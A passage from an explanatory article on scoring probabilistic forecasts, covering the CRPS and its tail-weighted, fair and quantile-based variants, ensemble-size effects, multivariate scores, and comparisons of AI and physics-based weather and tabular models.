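AI systems therefore have a clear advantage for temperature, at least when scored against ERA5, and mixed results for wind. The figures for deep records rest on few events. Heat went that far beyond the old record in only 28 combinations of place and time, compared with 5,129 in which it broke the record at all, and some of the 28 may be neighbouring cells in the same heatwave.

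Models that scored well on extremes did not always score well overall. For forecasts two days ahead, the ordinary CRPS values for wind from ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast were 19.5% and 18.6% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, although both models did better than the ensemble on record-breaking winds.

A better tail score can also come mostly from days when no extreme occurred. For heat two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in tail score at the record threshold came from cases where the record was not broken, because it gave less probability to records that did not occur. In cases where a record was broken, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms matters in forecasting rare events, but a city preparing for a heatwave also needs to know how well the forecast performs when one comes. By contrast, when deep cold records occurred,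 WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted score was about half that of the physics-based ensemble (0.38 °C compared with 0.74 °C).

Nor does a better score mean that the probabilities are right on average. Van Velthoven and colleagues divided the average forecast probability of a deep heat record by how often one occurred. Two days ahead, a ratio of 1 would have been correct, and they found:

- 8.3 for the physics-based ensemble;
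- 2.5 for GenCast-mini and 2.2 for U-Cast;
- 0.68 for WeatherNext 2 and 0.64 for ArchesWeatherGen.

All four AI systems beat the physics-based ensemble on the threshold-weighted CRPS, but two predicted deep heat records more than twice as often as they happened, and the other two predicted about a third too few. The AI systems' advantage grew at greater depths, partly because the physics-based ensemble exaggerated so badly.

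That exaggeration may be partly an artefact of the reference data. The thresholds came from ERA5, and three of the AI systems were trained only on ERA5, while the physics-based ensemble has a slightly different climate. When the researchers instead used the high-resolution forecast's starting conditions as the truth, those three systems' ordinary CRPS for temperature two days ahead was 43% to 61% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. WeatherNext 2, which had been fine-tuned on those starting conditions, scored 31% better than the ensemble. The three systems trained only on ERA5 generally lost their advantage at the old heat records, but in most cases they regained it at temperatures further above those records.

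Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that AI ensembles forecast extreme heat better than the European ensemble in every region and at every lead time they considered, even after statistical correction of the European forecasts. Measurements from weather stations, a more independent check, confirmed the result. Like Van Velthoven and colleagues, they attribute many of the reported weaknesses of AI models to comparisons between single forecasts that aim at different targets.

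### Training for tail calibration

A forecaster can check the tail more directly by testing its calibration. In their 2025 paper on tail calibration, Wessel and colleagues call a forecaster tail calibrated at a threshold if two conditions hold. First, the average forecast probability of passing the threshold must match how often outcomes pass it, which tests the forecast frequency of extremes. Second, for the outcomes that pass it, PIT values calculated from the part of the forecast above the threshold must be uniform, which tests the forecast severity.

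The researchers tested three kinds of model on forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 British weather stations. They used a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of observations exceeded. The models were a simple regression, a neural network that predicted the centre and width of a distribution with a fixed shape, and a generative network that produced samples without assuming a shape. The researchers trained all three by minimizing the CRPS. The models' overall calibration was good or nearly good, but they were generally miscalibrated above the threshold.

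They also trained each of the two networks 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. Within each set, the 100 versions had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration. Their tail calibration varied widely, ranging from reasonably good to severely wrong among versions of the first network. An organization that chose a version by CRPS would in effect be leaving the quality of its storm forecasts to chance.

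Wessel and colleagues then added a second term to the CRPS during training, either a direct penalty for tail miscalibration or the threshold-weighted CRPS. The table shows the changes on test data relative to training on the CRPS alone.

| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.77% worse |
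| Regression | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.09% worse |
| Fixed-shape network | Tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.12% worse |
| Fixed-shape network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.11% worse |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 0.98% worse |
| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.15% worse |

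The threshold-weighted CRPS looks like the safer choice, since it nearly halved tail miscalibration in all three models with almost no worsening of CRPS. The 187% figure for the regression's overall miscalibration is less alarming than it seems, because that miscalibration was small to begin with and the tail improved by more in absolute terms. Penalizing only the severity condition made the PIT values above the threshold more uniform but greatly worsened the forecasts on every other measure, because the models were no longer penalized for errors in the frequency of extremes.

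Training on the CRPS alone does not always produce poor forecasts of the tails. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir forecast daily peak winds at a Dutch station using an extreme value distribution, which is designed for maxima. Minimizing the CRPS did best at high thresholds and quantiles among the fitting methods they compared, although a Bayesian method did best overall.

### Scoring only the largest outcomes

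Bladt and Øhlenschlæger assess the tail index, which Brehmer and Strokorb showed ordinary scoring cannot do reliably. They divide each of the k largest observations by the (k+1)th largest, which serves as the threshold. For heavy-tailed data, the distribution of these ratios approaches a Pareto distribution that depends only on the tail index, so the method scores each candidate's Pareto distribution against the ratios. As the sample grows, k becomes a smaller share of it, and the threshold moves further into the tail, unlike a fixed threshold.

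The method avoids the earlier impossibility result by comparing only the limiting tails, so a forecaster cannot conceal a wrong tail by giving it a small weight in a mixture. But the score therefore does not measure how often extremes occur or how large they are in absolute terms. The theory also assumes that all observations share one distribution, which rules out forecasts that change from day to day, although the method still worked in simulations where the scale of the data varied.

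Identifying the correct tail index with the logarithmic score takes a lot of data. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger simulated outcomes with a tail index of 1 and used the score to choose among 1.25, 1, 0.83 and 0.67. With 1,000 observations, the correct index did not reliably score best. With 100,000, it scored best in all 100 simulations for one type of distribution, but for another it did so consistently only when k was a small share of the sample.

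They also applied the method to 1,340 American claims for injuries in car accidents. Tail indices of 1.25 and 1 tied for first among five candidates. The difference matters greatly to an insurer, because the average claim is finite with an index of 1.25 but infinite with an index of 1. Among claimants without a lawyer, an index of 2 scored best, which suggests a lighter tail.

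## How is the score computed from samples, quantiles or formulas?

Evaluators rarely need to compute the CRPS integral numerically. Many standard distributions have an exact formula for the score. For an ensemble, the score is a sum over its members, and for a list of quantiles, an average of pinball losses approximates it.

### Exact formulas

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let z = (y − μ)/σ. Then

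CRPS = σ · [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where Φ and φ are the CDF and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a coffee roaster's forecast has a mean of 100 kilograms and a standard deviation of 20, and sales turn out to be 130. Then z = 1.5, and the score is 20 × (1.300 + 0.259 − 0.564) = 19.9 kilograms. A point forecast of 100 would score 30.

The R package scoringRules, by Jordan and colleagues, has formulas for many other distributions. The skewed ones include the log-normal, gamma, exponential, beta and log-logistic. The heavy-tailed ones include Student's t, the generalized Pareto and the generalized extreme value distribution, and their formulas apply only when the tail index is above 1, because the mean must be finite. The package also has a formula for mixtures of normal distributions, which covers forecasts with several peaks, and versions that put some probability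 on exactly zero, as rain forecasts need.

In *The Continuous Rank Probability Score of a Generalized Beta-Prime Distribution*, LeDuc (2026) derived a CRPS formula for a flexible family of distributions that economists use to model incomes. The family includes the Singh–Maddala and Dagum distributions, which had no known CRPS formula before. LeDuc compared the formula with simulations of 40 million draws for 15 combinations of parameters and outcomes, and the two never differed by more than 0.2%.

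### Scoring an ensemble

For an ensemble with members x₁, …, x_M, the usual method gives each member a probability of 1/M. The distance form of the CRPS then becomes

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the double sum runs over every ordered pair of members.

Suppose four simulations of the roaster's sales give 80, 90, 110 and 160 kilograms, and actual sales are 120. The simulations miss by 40, 30, 10 and 40, an average of 30. The differences between the six pairs of simulations are 10, 30, 80, 20, 70 and 50, which add up to 260. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it is 520, and dividing it by 2 × 4² gives 16.25. The score is 30 − 16.25 = 13.75 kilograms.

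Comparing every pair is slow for large samples, since 20,000 draws form about 200 million pairs. Sorting the members first avoids this. If x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest member, the same score is

CRPS = (2/M) Σ (1{y < x₍ᵢ₎} − (i − ½)/M) · (x₍ᵢ₎ − y).

Each term is the doubled pinball loss of one member, treated as a forecast of the quantile at level (i − ½)/M. With four members, the levels are 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. The doubled losses in the example are 10, 22.5, 12.5 and 10, which again average 13.75. Both formulas also work for the threshold-weighted CRPS after clipping.

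Large samples give accurate scores. Jordan and colleagues scored forecasts of US economic growth for the four quarters of 2014, using 20,000 draws from a statistical model. The scores differed by less than 1% from those computed with a smoother method that uses the model's parameters.

Fitting a normal distribution to the members and scoring that instead is riskier. Jordan and colleagues noted in 2018 that Model Evaluation Tools, a widely available meteorological package, did this. For an ensemble with half its members at 0 and half at 10, the normal fit would raise the score from 2.50 to 3.01, erasing the advantage of forecasting two peaks.

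### Why small ensembles score worse

Now suppose that the members are independent random draws from a forecast distribution F. The average distance to the outcome is right on average, whatever the number of members. The average distance between members is too small, because M of the M² pairs compare a member with itself and contribute zero. Only a share 1 − 1/M of the spread is subtracted, so the expected score is

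CRPS(F, y) + E|X − X′| / (2M).

If F is the true distribution, its expected CRPS is ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from F. This is the best possible expected score. An ensemble of M independent draws from F has an expected score (1 + 1/M) times as large, which is 10% too high with 10 members and 2% with 50.

This penalty can give a worse forecasting system the better score because it has more ensemble members. If outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, an ideal ensemble of 10 members has an expected score of 0.621, while an ensemble of 50 members with only half the correct standard deviation has an expected score of 0.616.

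The uncorrected score also rewards overconfidence. The last column below shows the standard deviation that gives the best expected score when the members are drawn at random from a normal distribution with the right mean. The correct standard deviation is 1.

| Members | Expected CRPS of an ideal ensemble | Standard deviation with the best expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.846 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.705 | 0.63 |
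| 10 | 0.621 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.575 | 0.96 |

Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, gives an example of the same incentive with the Brier score. An event has a 25% chance of occurring, and the ensemble has a single member that forecasts either yes or no. The member's expected score is 0.375 if it forecasts yes at random 25% of the time, and 0.25 if it always forecasts no.

Ensemble size also affects comparisons between an ensemble and a formula. Jordan and colleagues scored forecasts of three-day rainfall at Innsbruck on a square-root scale. The raw ensemble of 11 members had an average CRPS of 1.321, while three regression models based on it scored about 0.875. An ideal ensemble of 11 members would score only 9% worse than the distribution it was drawn from, so faults in the raw forecasts probably explain the rest of the gap.

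### The fair correction

Dividing the double sum by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M² corrects this by leaving out each member's comparison with itself. In the four-member example, the change raises the subtracted term from 16.25 to 21.67 and lowers the score from 13.75 to 8.33.

Ferro calls a score *fair* if its expected value, averaged over the random members and the outcome, is best when the members come from the true distribution. The corrected CRPS is fair for independent members, and its expected value does not depend on the number of members.

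Whether to use the correction depends on what the evaluator wants to judge. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) argues that the correction is appropriate for comparing systems with different ensemble sizes or judging the distribution the members are drawn from. Both reasons applied when Van Velthoven and colleagues compared AI and physics-based ensembles of 32, 50 or 64 members on record-breaking weather.

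The uncorrected score makes more sense when users have only the ensemble members. A flood agency that receives 10 simulations has to act on those 10, and the fair score would describe a larger ensemble that it doesn't have. *Ensemble forecasts*, the documentation of the Python package scoringrules, gives this reason for using the uncorrected score by default. The correction is also wrong for members that a forecaster placed at chosen quantiles, because they are not random draws. It cannot score a single point forecast either, because it divides by M − 1, which is then zero.

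### Training on the fair score

Developers of AI weather models often train on very small ensembles to save computing time, which makes the fair score attractive. But with two members, the fair CRPS is

½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂|).

If the outcome lies between the two members, the score is zero, however far apart they are. Simulations of 0 and 1,000 kilograms would get a perfect score if sales were 120. If both members are on the same side of the outcome, the score is the distance to the nearer one. *DLESyM-Ocean* (2026), which describes an AI model of the upper ocean and sea ice, points out that the farther member then has no effect on training.

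This does little harm in evaluation. Over many cases, members that are too far apart will sometimes both miss on the same side, and the average score is still best for the true distribution. But in training, a single case may give the model no signal about how to improve.

Larger ensembles have a milder version of the problem. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, note that if all members but one equal the outcome, the remaining member can take any value without changing the fair score. The low-precision arithmetic that speeds up training makes such ties more likely. They trained the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' model with two or four members and introduced an "almost fair" CRPS:

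0.95 × fair CRPS + 0.05 × uncorrected CRPS.

In the example with simulations of 0 and 1,000 kilograms, the uncorrected score is 250, so the almost fair score is 12.5 instead of zero. The almost fair score has a small bias. It is 2.5% too high for an ideal two-member ensemble, compared with 50% for the uncorrected CRPS. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) used the same weights in later experiments with the model.

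The fair score can reward ensembles that are too wide when their members are not independent. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, studied this problem in methods that correct each member using information from the others, such as the ensemble mean.

Roberts derived the effect for a linear correction, which rescales the ensemble mean and the members' distances from it. Suppose a three-member ensemble is already perfectly reliable, and the predictable and unpredictable parts of the outcome each have a variance of 1. The correction with the best expected fair score then moves the members 2.4 times as far from their mean. The expected fair score falls from 0.564 to 0.446, which is better than the true distribution would get. With 10 members, the best correction still widens the ensemble by 23%.

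Roberts found the same kind of miscalibration in a neural network that combined information across ensemble members. A version that processed each member separately, but several lead times together, produced reliable forecasts whether Roberts trained it on three members or nine.

### Approximating the score from a few quantiles

Many forecasters publish only a few quantiles. The CRPS is twice the integral of the pinball loss over all quantile levels, so averaging twice the pinball loss over the published levels approximates the CRPS. The factor of 2 is easy to omit, and the scoringrules documentation leaves it out of the integral, although its ensemble formulas are correct.

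The weighted interval score, which Bracher and colleagues proposed for epidemic forecasts in 2021, arranges these losses by interval. Suppose an interval from l to u should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Its penalty is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval, or zero if the outcome is inside).

The combined score for K intervals and a median is the sum of each interval score multiplied by its α/2, plus half the median's absolute error, all divided by K + ½. This equals the average of twice the pinball loss over the 2K + 1 quantiles.

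The roaster's log-normal sales forecast has a median of 100 kilograms, a 50% interval from 71 to 140 and a 90% interval from 44 to 228. If sales are 210, they fall 70 above the 50% interval and inside the 90% interval. The median contributes 55 to the score, the 50% interval 87 and the 90% interval 9. Dividing their sum by 2.5 gives a score of about 61, compared with an exact CRPS of 73.

Time-series benchmarks commonly average the doubled losses at the nine deciles, from 10% to 90%, which gives 81 in the same example. This average is usually too high because it leaves out the lowest and highest levels, where losses tend to be small. For a correct normal forecast, its expected value is 9% above the exact CRPS. Dividing the probability range into nine equal slices and using the quantile at the middle of each, from 5.6% to 94.4%, would reduce the error to 0.8%. Scores based on different sets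 of quantiles are not comparable.

More seriously, the approximation ignores everything beyond the outermost quantile. Suppose insurance claims, in thousands of euros, follow the generalized Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5 from the earlier comparison of heavy tails. The mean claim is 3.00 and the 90% quantile is 5.46. One insurer forecasts this distribution. Another uses the same distribution up to the 90% quantile but places the remaining 10% of the probability at 5.46, which rules out any larger claim.

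The two forecasts have the same nine deciles, so they get the same score whatever the outcome. But the second forecast has a mean of 1.61, and an insurer that set premiums by it would collect little more than half of what it needed. Adding a 99% quantile helps only partly. A forecast that copied the distribution up to that quantile and ruled out anything larger would have a mean of 2.35, still 22% too low.

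The exact CRPS does detect the first of these errors, but only just. Its expected value rises from 2.25 to 2.28.

### Forecasting several quantities together

The CRPS scores one quantity at a time, so it does not measure whether a forecast combines several quantities correctly. Suppose a river will flood on either Monday or Tuesday, with 100 units of extra flow on that day and none on the other. One ensemble has two members, one for each possibility. Another has one member with floods on both days and one with no flood. Both ensembles get the same CRPS for each day, even though the second contains neither possible outcome.

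On each day, both ensembles contain one 0 and one 100, so their daily scores are identical. Both members of the first ensemble predict a total of 100, which is correct. The members of the second predict totals of 0 and 200, and its uncorrected CRPS for the total is 50.

Ruparell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) give a more realistic example in *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS*, a technical memo from the European weather centre. They simulated an ensemble of 11 river-flow forecasts over 10 days, which disagreed about when the flow would peak but predicted similar total volumes. They then built artificial trajectories from the daily quantiles, so that one had the highest value every day, another the second highest, and so on.

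| | Original trajectories | Trajectories from daily quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS for each day's flow | 15 to 45, depending on the day | the same |
| CRPS for total flow | 127 | 438 |
| CRPS for the variance of flow | 8.2 | 31.5 |

In the artificial trajectories, the timing of the peak is fairly certain and the volume very uncertain, the opposite of the original ensemble. The size of the difference comes from a single made-up flood, so we can infer little from it about typical forecasts. But anyone who receives only daily quantiles faces the same ambiguity, because many different sets of trajectories have the same daily quantiles.

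Ruparell and colleagues recommend calculating the feature that matters, such as total flow, for every ensemble member and for the outcome, and then applying the CRPS to those values. The score remains proper, but it measures performance only on the features the evaluator included.

Two common scores assess the joint forecast directly. One is the energy score, which in the two-day flood example is 35 for the correct ensemble and 65 for the other. Its main weakness is that it often changes little when a forecast misstates how quantities vary together. Suppose two quantities each follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.8. A forecast that gets each distribution right but treats the quantities as independent has an expected energy score only 3% above the best possible. Pic and colleagues cite research showing that the score distinguishes forecasts less well as the number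 of quantities grows.

The variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill proposed in 2015, focuses on those relationships. For each pair of quantities, it takes the observed absolute difference, raised to a chosen power, and compares it with the average of the same value across the ensemble's members. The score is the weighted sum of the squared gaps, with weights that the evaluator can choose. In the flood example, the correct ensemble scores zero because its members always differ by 100 between the two days, as the river does. But an ensemble that predicted 1,000 units too much on both days would also score zero, because adding the same amount to every quantity leaves the differences unchanged.

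## How much do rankings change when the score replaces point errors?

Rankings usually change little. A model with better information tends to score better on both RMSE and the CRPS, and most models that switch places were nearly tied. Larger changes mostly involve models whose predictive distributions are much better or worse than their point forecasts.

### Why the two usually agree

Suppose a model's errors are normal with standard deviation σ, and its forecasts are normal with standard deviation s times σ. Its RMSE is σ. The earlier formula for forecasts of the wrong width gives an expected CRPS of σ times a number that depends only on s. If two models have the same s, the one with a 5% lower RMSE also has a 5% lower CRPS. The order can reverse only if the more accurate model's forecast spread is too wide or too narrow. The table shows how far off that spread must be when the other model's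 spread is exactly right.

| RMSE advantage | Advantage disappears if the spread is too small by | Or too large by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 21% |
| 5% | 41% | 52% |
| 20% | 81% | 131% |

A modest error in spread can reverse the ranking of two forecasts with nearly equal point errors, but only an extreme one can cancel a 20% advantage in point error. Rankings can differ more when outcomes are skewed or two-peaked, because a forecast can have the right mean and spread but the wrong shape.

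### ScoringBench: 51 models on 101 datasets

Landsgesell and colleagues tested this agreement on real data with ScoringBench, which they updated in October 2026. It has 101 regression datasets on subjects such as house prices, air pollution and wine quality. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and predicts each part with a model given only the other four. No model received more than 2,400 rows at a time. They ranked the 51 models on each dataset and averaged the ranks, so datasets with large values had no extra influence.

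The table shows places for some of the models, with mean ranks in brackets. Several are versions of TabPFNv2.5 tuned (trained further) on a particular score. One such score, the continuous ranked logarithmic score (CRLS), resembles the CRPS but uses a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one at each threshold.

| Model | CRPS | RMSE | 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExaOneTabular | 1 (8.7) | 1 (8.6) | 1 |
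| TabPFNv3 | 2 (8.7) | 2 (9.9) | 2 |
| TabPFNv2.5, tuned on CRLS | 3 (11.1) | 3 (12.6) | 3 |
| TabPFNv2.5, tuned on CRPS | 7 (12.7) | 11 (15.8) | 10 |
| TabICLv2 | 12 (14.1) | 13 (15.9) | 5 |
| TabPFNv2.5, tuned on squared error | 14 (14.8) | 5 (14.1) | 18 |
| TabPFNv2.5, not tuned | 24 (18.2) | 25 (19.3) | 24 |
| TabPFNv2.6 | 28 (22.9) | 22 (18.1) | 28 |
| TabICLv2 with a conformal wrapper | 31 (32.0) | 30 (23.2) | 32 |
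| XGBoost (decision trees) | 36 (39.0) | 38 (39.0) | 36 |
| FlexCode with a random forest | 37 (39.6) | 44 (42.4) | 45 |

The same three models lead all three lists. Across all 51 models, the rank correlation between the CRPS and RMSE lists is about 0.98. Models move two places on average, and only six move more than five.

Many of these changes in rank could be due to chance. With this many models and datasets, two mean ranks must differ by about 8.4 to be significantly different at the 5% level. No two models whose order differs between the CRPS and RMSE rankings are that far apart in either ranking.

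Landsgesell and colleagues cite TabPFNv2.6 as an example. It ranks ahead of the untuned TabPFNv2.5 on RMSE and behind it on CRPS, but the gaps in mean rank are only 1.2 and 4.7, respectively. The comparison with the version tuned on CRPS is more informative. That version leads TabPFNv2.6 by a clear 10.2 on CRPS, but its lead of 2.3 on RMSE is not a clear difference. Someone who looked only at RMSE would have little reason to choose between them.

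RMSE also understates the effect of a conformal wrapper, which rebuilds a model's distribution from its past errors. Adding one to TabICLv2 worsened its mean rank by 17.8 on CRPS but by only 7.3 on RMSE. TabICLv2 already learns its quantiles with a loss that approximates the CRPS, and Landsgesell and colleagues conclude that the wrapper damages the distribution learned in training.

### What "negligible" means on the leaderboard

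ScoringBench also uses a measure called Akinshin's gamma to label the size of each model's gap to the leader. On the CRPS list, the gap is labelled "negligible" for every model in the top half and many below it. Even XGBoost gets this label, although its mean rank is 30 places worse than the leader's and its median CRPS across datasets is 26% higher (0.475 vs. 0.378).

The label "negligible" is misleading here. Gamma divides the gap between two models' medians by the spread of their scores across datasets. ScoringBench calculates it from the original scores, so much of that spread reflects differences in the datasets' units and difficulty. A large improvement on every dataset could therefore still be labelled negligible. Landsgesell and colleagues acknowledge that the original scales make comparison harder, and they also rank the models by standardized scores, which gives almost the same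 order.

The rankings were also similar when the researchers capped the datasets at between 1,000 and 8,000 rows. But they cite a 2013 study by Merkle and Steyvers in which the Brier and logarithmic scores, both proper scores for probability forecasts, produced rankings with a correlation of only 0.15. In the Covid-19 forecasts discussed earlier, replacing the logarithmic score with the CRPS also moved some of the ten forecasters by several places. Choosing between two scores for distributions can therefore change rankings more than replacing RMSE with the CRPS.

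### Training on a score does not guarantee winning on it

In a separate paper, Landsgesell and colleagues tested whether developers who know which score an evaluator will use should train on that score. They tuned TabPFNv2.5 on many scores and evaluated every version on all of them.

The scores included energy scores with different exponents β, which determine how heavily large errors count relative to small ones. For example, one point forecast might always be 0.1 too high, while another is exactly right except in one fifteenth of cases, where it misses by 2.

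| Exponent β | Always 0.1 too high | Occasional miss of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 1 (absolute error) | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2 (squared error) | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Tuned versions of TabPFN did not consistently do best at the exponent used to tune them. The version tuned with β = 0.5 was among the best at every exponent, while versions tuned with larger exponents often lost at their own.

The October leaderboards show the same pattern:

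- On CRPS, the version tuned on CRPS finished behind three other tuned versions.
- On RMSE, the version tuned on squared error finished behind only the one tuned on CRLS.
- On the 90% interval score, the version tuned on that score finished 17th, behind 11 versions tuned on something else.

The version tuned on CRLS beat all the other tuned versions on all three lists. All these versions started from one model and were tuned with one procedure, so the result does not show that CRLS is the best training score in general. The researchers suggest that the training score may interact with the length of training, the model's capacity and other settings, but their experiments do not separate these causes. They recommend choosing the training score by experiment.

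The effects were also small. Tuning on squared error lowered RMSE by about 1% on average. Only the best and worst tuned versions differed clearly in mean CRPS rank (11.1 for tuning on CRLS and 19.7 for tuning on the interval score). With differences this small, a slight change in spread can determine the order.

### Why squared error blurs weather forecasts

The training score has a larger effect in weather forecasting, because a model trained on squared error tends to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 20 metres per second to one of two towns, with equal chance, and leave the other calm. A forecaster could guess one town, predict 10 metres per second in both, or issue a two-member ensemble, with the storm in a different town in each member. The table shows average scores per town, using the ensemble's mean for the squared error.

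| Forecast | Mean squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Storm in one town, chosen by guessing | 200 | 10 |
| 10 metres per second in both towns | 100 | 10 |
| Ensemble with one storm in each member | 100 | 5 |

The single-storm forecast does badly on squared error because a wrong guess counts twice, once where the storm was forecast and once where it struck. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Blurring the storm avoids the double penalty but predicts winds of 10 metres per second, which will not occur in either town. The ensemble has the same squared error as the blurred forecast but half the CRPS, and both of its members contain a full-strength storm.

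The first generation of AI weather models were trained on squared error and produced single forecasts. Lang and colleagues compared one of these models, AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with AIFS-CRPS, the ensemble version they trained on an almost fair CRPS. Maps and measurements of fine detail showed that AIFS forecasts became smoother further ahead. Individual members of AIFS-CRPS kept a realistic amount of detail even ten days ahead.

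An ensemble of models trained on squared error is a poor substitute, because each model smooths its forecast and the ensemble tends to have too little spread.

### Measured gains on both metrics

Lang and colleagues also compared AIFS-CRPS with the centre's physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024, with 50 members each. For most upper-air variables, such as wind at about 10 kilometres, AIFS-CRPS did better on both the CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble mean, by 5% to 20%.

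However, AIFS-CRPS could do worse than the physics-based ensemble in the stratosphere, to which the training score gave little weight. Its higher-resolution version forecast rain better for about eight days and worse after that, probably because its spread was too small. The spread was too large for pressure patterns in the middle atmosphere outside the tropics. The researchers attribute this mainly to the starting conditions, which they took from the physics-based ensemble, and report that smaller initial perturbations improved the match between spread and error in early tests.

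Google DeepMind used similar training for FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) compared FGN with GenCast, the company's previous ensemble model, on 2023 weather. They scored 56 members from each model for many combinations of variable, height and lead time.

| | CRPS | RMSE of the ensemble mean |
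|---|---|---|
| Combinations in which FGN did better | 99.9% | 100% |
| Average improvement | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Largest improvement | 18% | 18% |

The percentage gains on the two metrics are almost equal. Under the earlier formula, they would be equal if FGN's forecasts were more accurate but their uncertainty estimates were no better. The slightly larger gain on CRPS is consistent with the finding that GenCast's spread was a little less well calibrated during the first week.

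These comparisons do not show how much of the gain came from training on the CRPS. GenCast was already a probabilistic model, trained by diffusion rather than on the CRPS. FGN also combines four networks, each about three times the size of GenCast. But Alet and colleagues found that a single, smaller network without the final stages of training beat GenCast on almost every measure.

### Keeping the map coherent

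Training on the CRPS at each location has a weakness in principle, because the score does not measure whether a forecast combines the separate values correctly, as in the earlier example of a flood on one of two days.

FGN's design largely avoids this problem. Each forecast step has about 87 million output values, but all its randomness comes from 32 random numbers that affect the calculation everywhere on the globe, so the network cannot easily vary one town independently of its neighbours. Alet and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than a guarantee, that learning how places vary together is then the easiest way to get a good CRPS at each one.

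When the forecasts were averaged over regions of 120 to 3,828 kilometres before scoring, FGN's CRPS was 8.7% better than GenCast's on average, a larger advantage than at single locations. For forecasts three to five and a half days ahead, FGN also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones about as accurately as GenCast did with a day's less lead time. Part of that gain came from FGN's shorter time steps, which helped the storm-tracking software. Some maps contained faint honeycomb patterns, possibly because 32 random numbers were too few.

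CRPS-trained ensembles have since come into regular use. The European centre has run an ensemble version of AIFS operationally since July 2025, and WeatherNext 2 was one of the four AI systems in the 2026 comparison on record-breaking weather.

### Turning point forecasts into distributions

Many weather models still issue a single forecast. The CRPS of a single forecast equals its absolute error, so comparing it directly with an ensemble penalizes it for not expressing uncertainty. Comparing single forecasts by RMSE can also be unfair, because AI developers can train models to minimize squared error, while physics-based models simulate one possible course of the weather.

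Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, propose converting every model's past point forecasts into distributions by the same method and then comparing the average CRPS, which they call the potential CRPS. The conversion uses isotonic regression, which Arnold and colleagues used to recalibrate rain forecasts. Here it requires that a higher point forecast not lead to a lower distribution.

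The calculation works one threshold at a time. Suppose a coffee roaster made four monthly forecasts:

| Point forecast (kg) | Actual sales (kg) | Converted forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | certain of 90 | 0 |
| 100 | 130 | 110 or 130, equally likely | 5 |
| 120 | 110 | 110 or 130, equally likely | 5 |
| 140 | 150 | certain of 150 | 0 |

Sales were at most 120 kilograms in the first and third months but not in the second and fourth, so the observed values for this event are 1, 0, 1, 0. The probability of low sales should not rise as the forecast rises, so the second and third values are in the wrong order. The method replaces both with their average, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Repeating this at every threshold produces the distributions in the table.

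The potential CRPS is 2.5 kilograms, compared with an MAE of 15 for the original forecasts. A forecast that always gave the four outcomes equal probability would score 12.5, so the skill relative to it is 80%.

This result is far too good because the method fits the distributions to the same four outcomes it scores. Gneiting and colleagues recommend samples of hundreds to a few thousand, where this advantage is slight. To compare a point forecast with a real ensemble, an evaluator should fit the conversion on past cases and score it on new ones.

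### What the conversion removes

The potential CRPS depends only on the order of a model's forecasts, so adding 10 to every forecast or doubling them all leaves the score unchanged. Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes from a skewed distribution that depended on a "weather state". Four forecasters all knew the state but reported different numbers.

| Reported number | RMSE | MAE | Pinball loss at 90% | Potential CRPS |
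|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weather state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

Each point error favors the forecaster who reported the matching feature, while the potential CRPS scores all four equally because they had the same information. It therefore measures what someone could learn from a forecast after correcting it. Any bias would still affect a person who reads the uncorrected forecast, so the ordinary error remains relevant to them. Gneiting and colleagues consider it better in principle to announce an error measure in advance, and offer their method for cases where that would be unfair.

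The conversion also cannot remove random noise from a forecast. Suppose one forecaster reports the true mean, which is a smoothed forecast. Another knows the same distribution but reports a random draw from it, much as a single physics-based simulation shows one possible storm track. In the earlier normal "state of the atmosphere" example, the random draw's RMSE is 41% higher than the mean's. After conversion, its expected CRPS is still 22% higher.

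### GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the physics-based model

Gneiting and colleagues applied the method to forecasts for 2020 from WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the European centre's high-resolution physics-based model. All three started from the centre's operational estimate of the weather and were judged against it. The forecasts covered surface pressure, temperature and wind speed, from one to ten days ahead.

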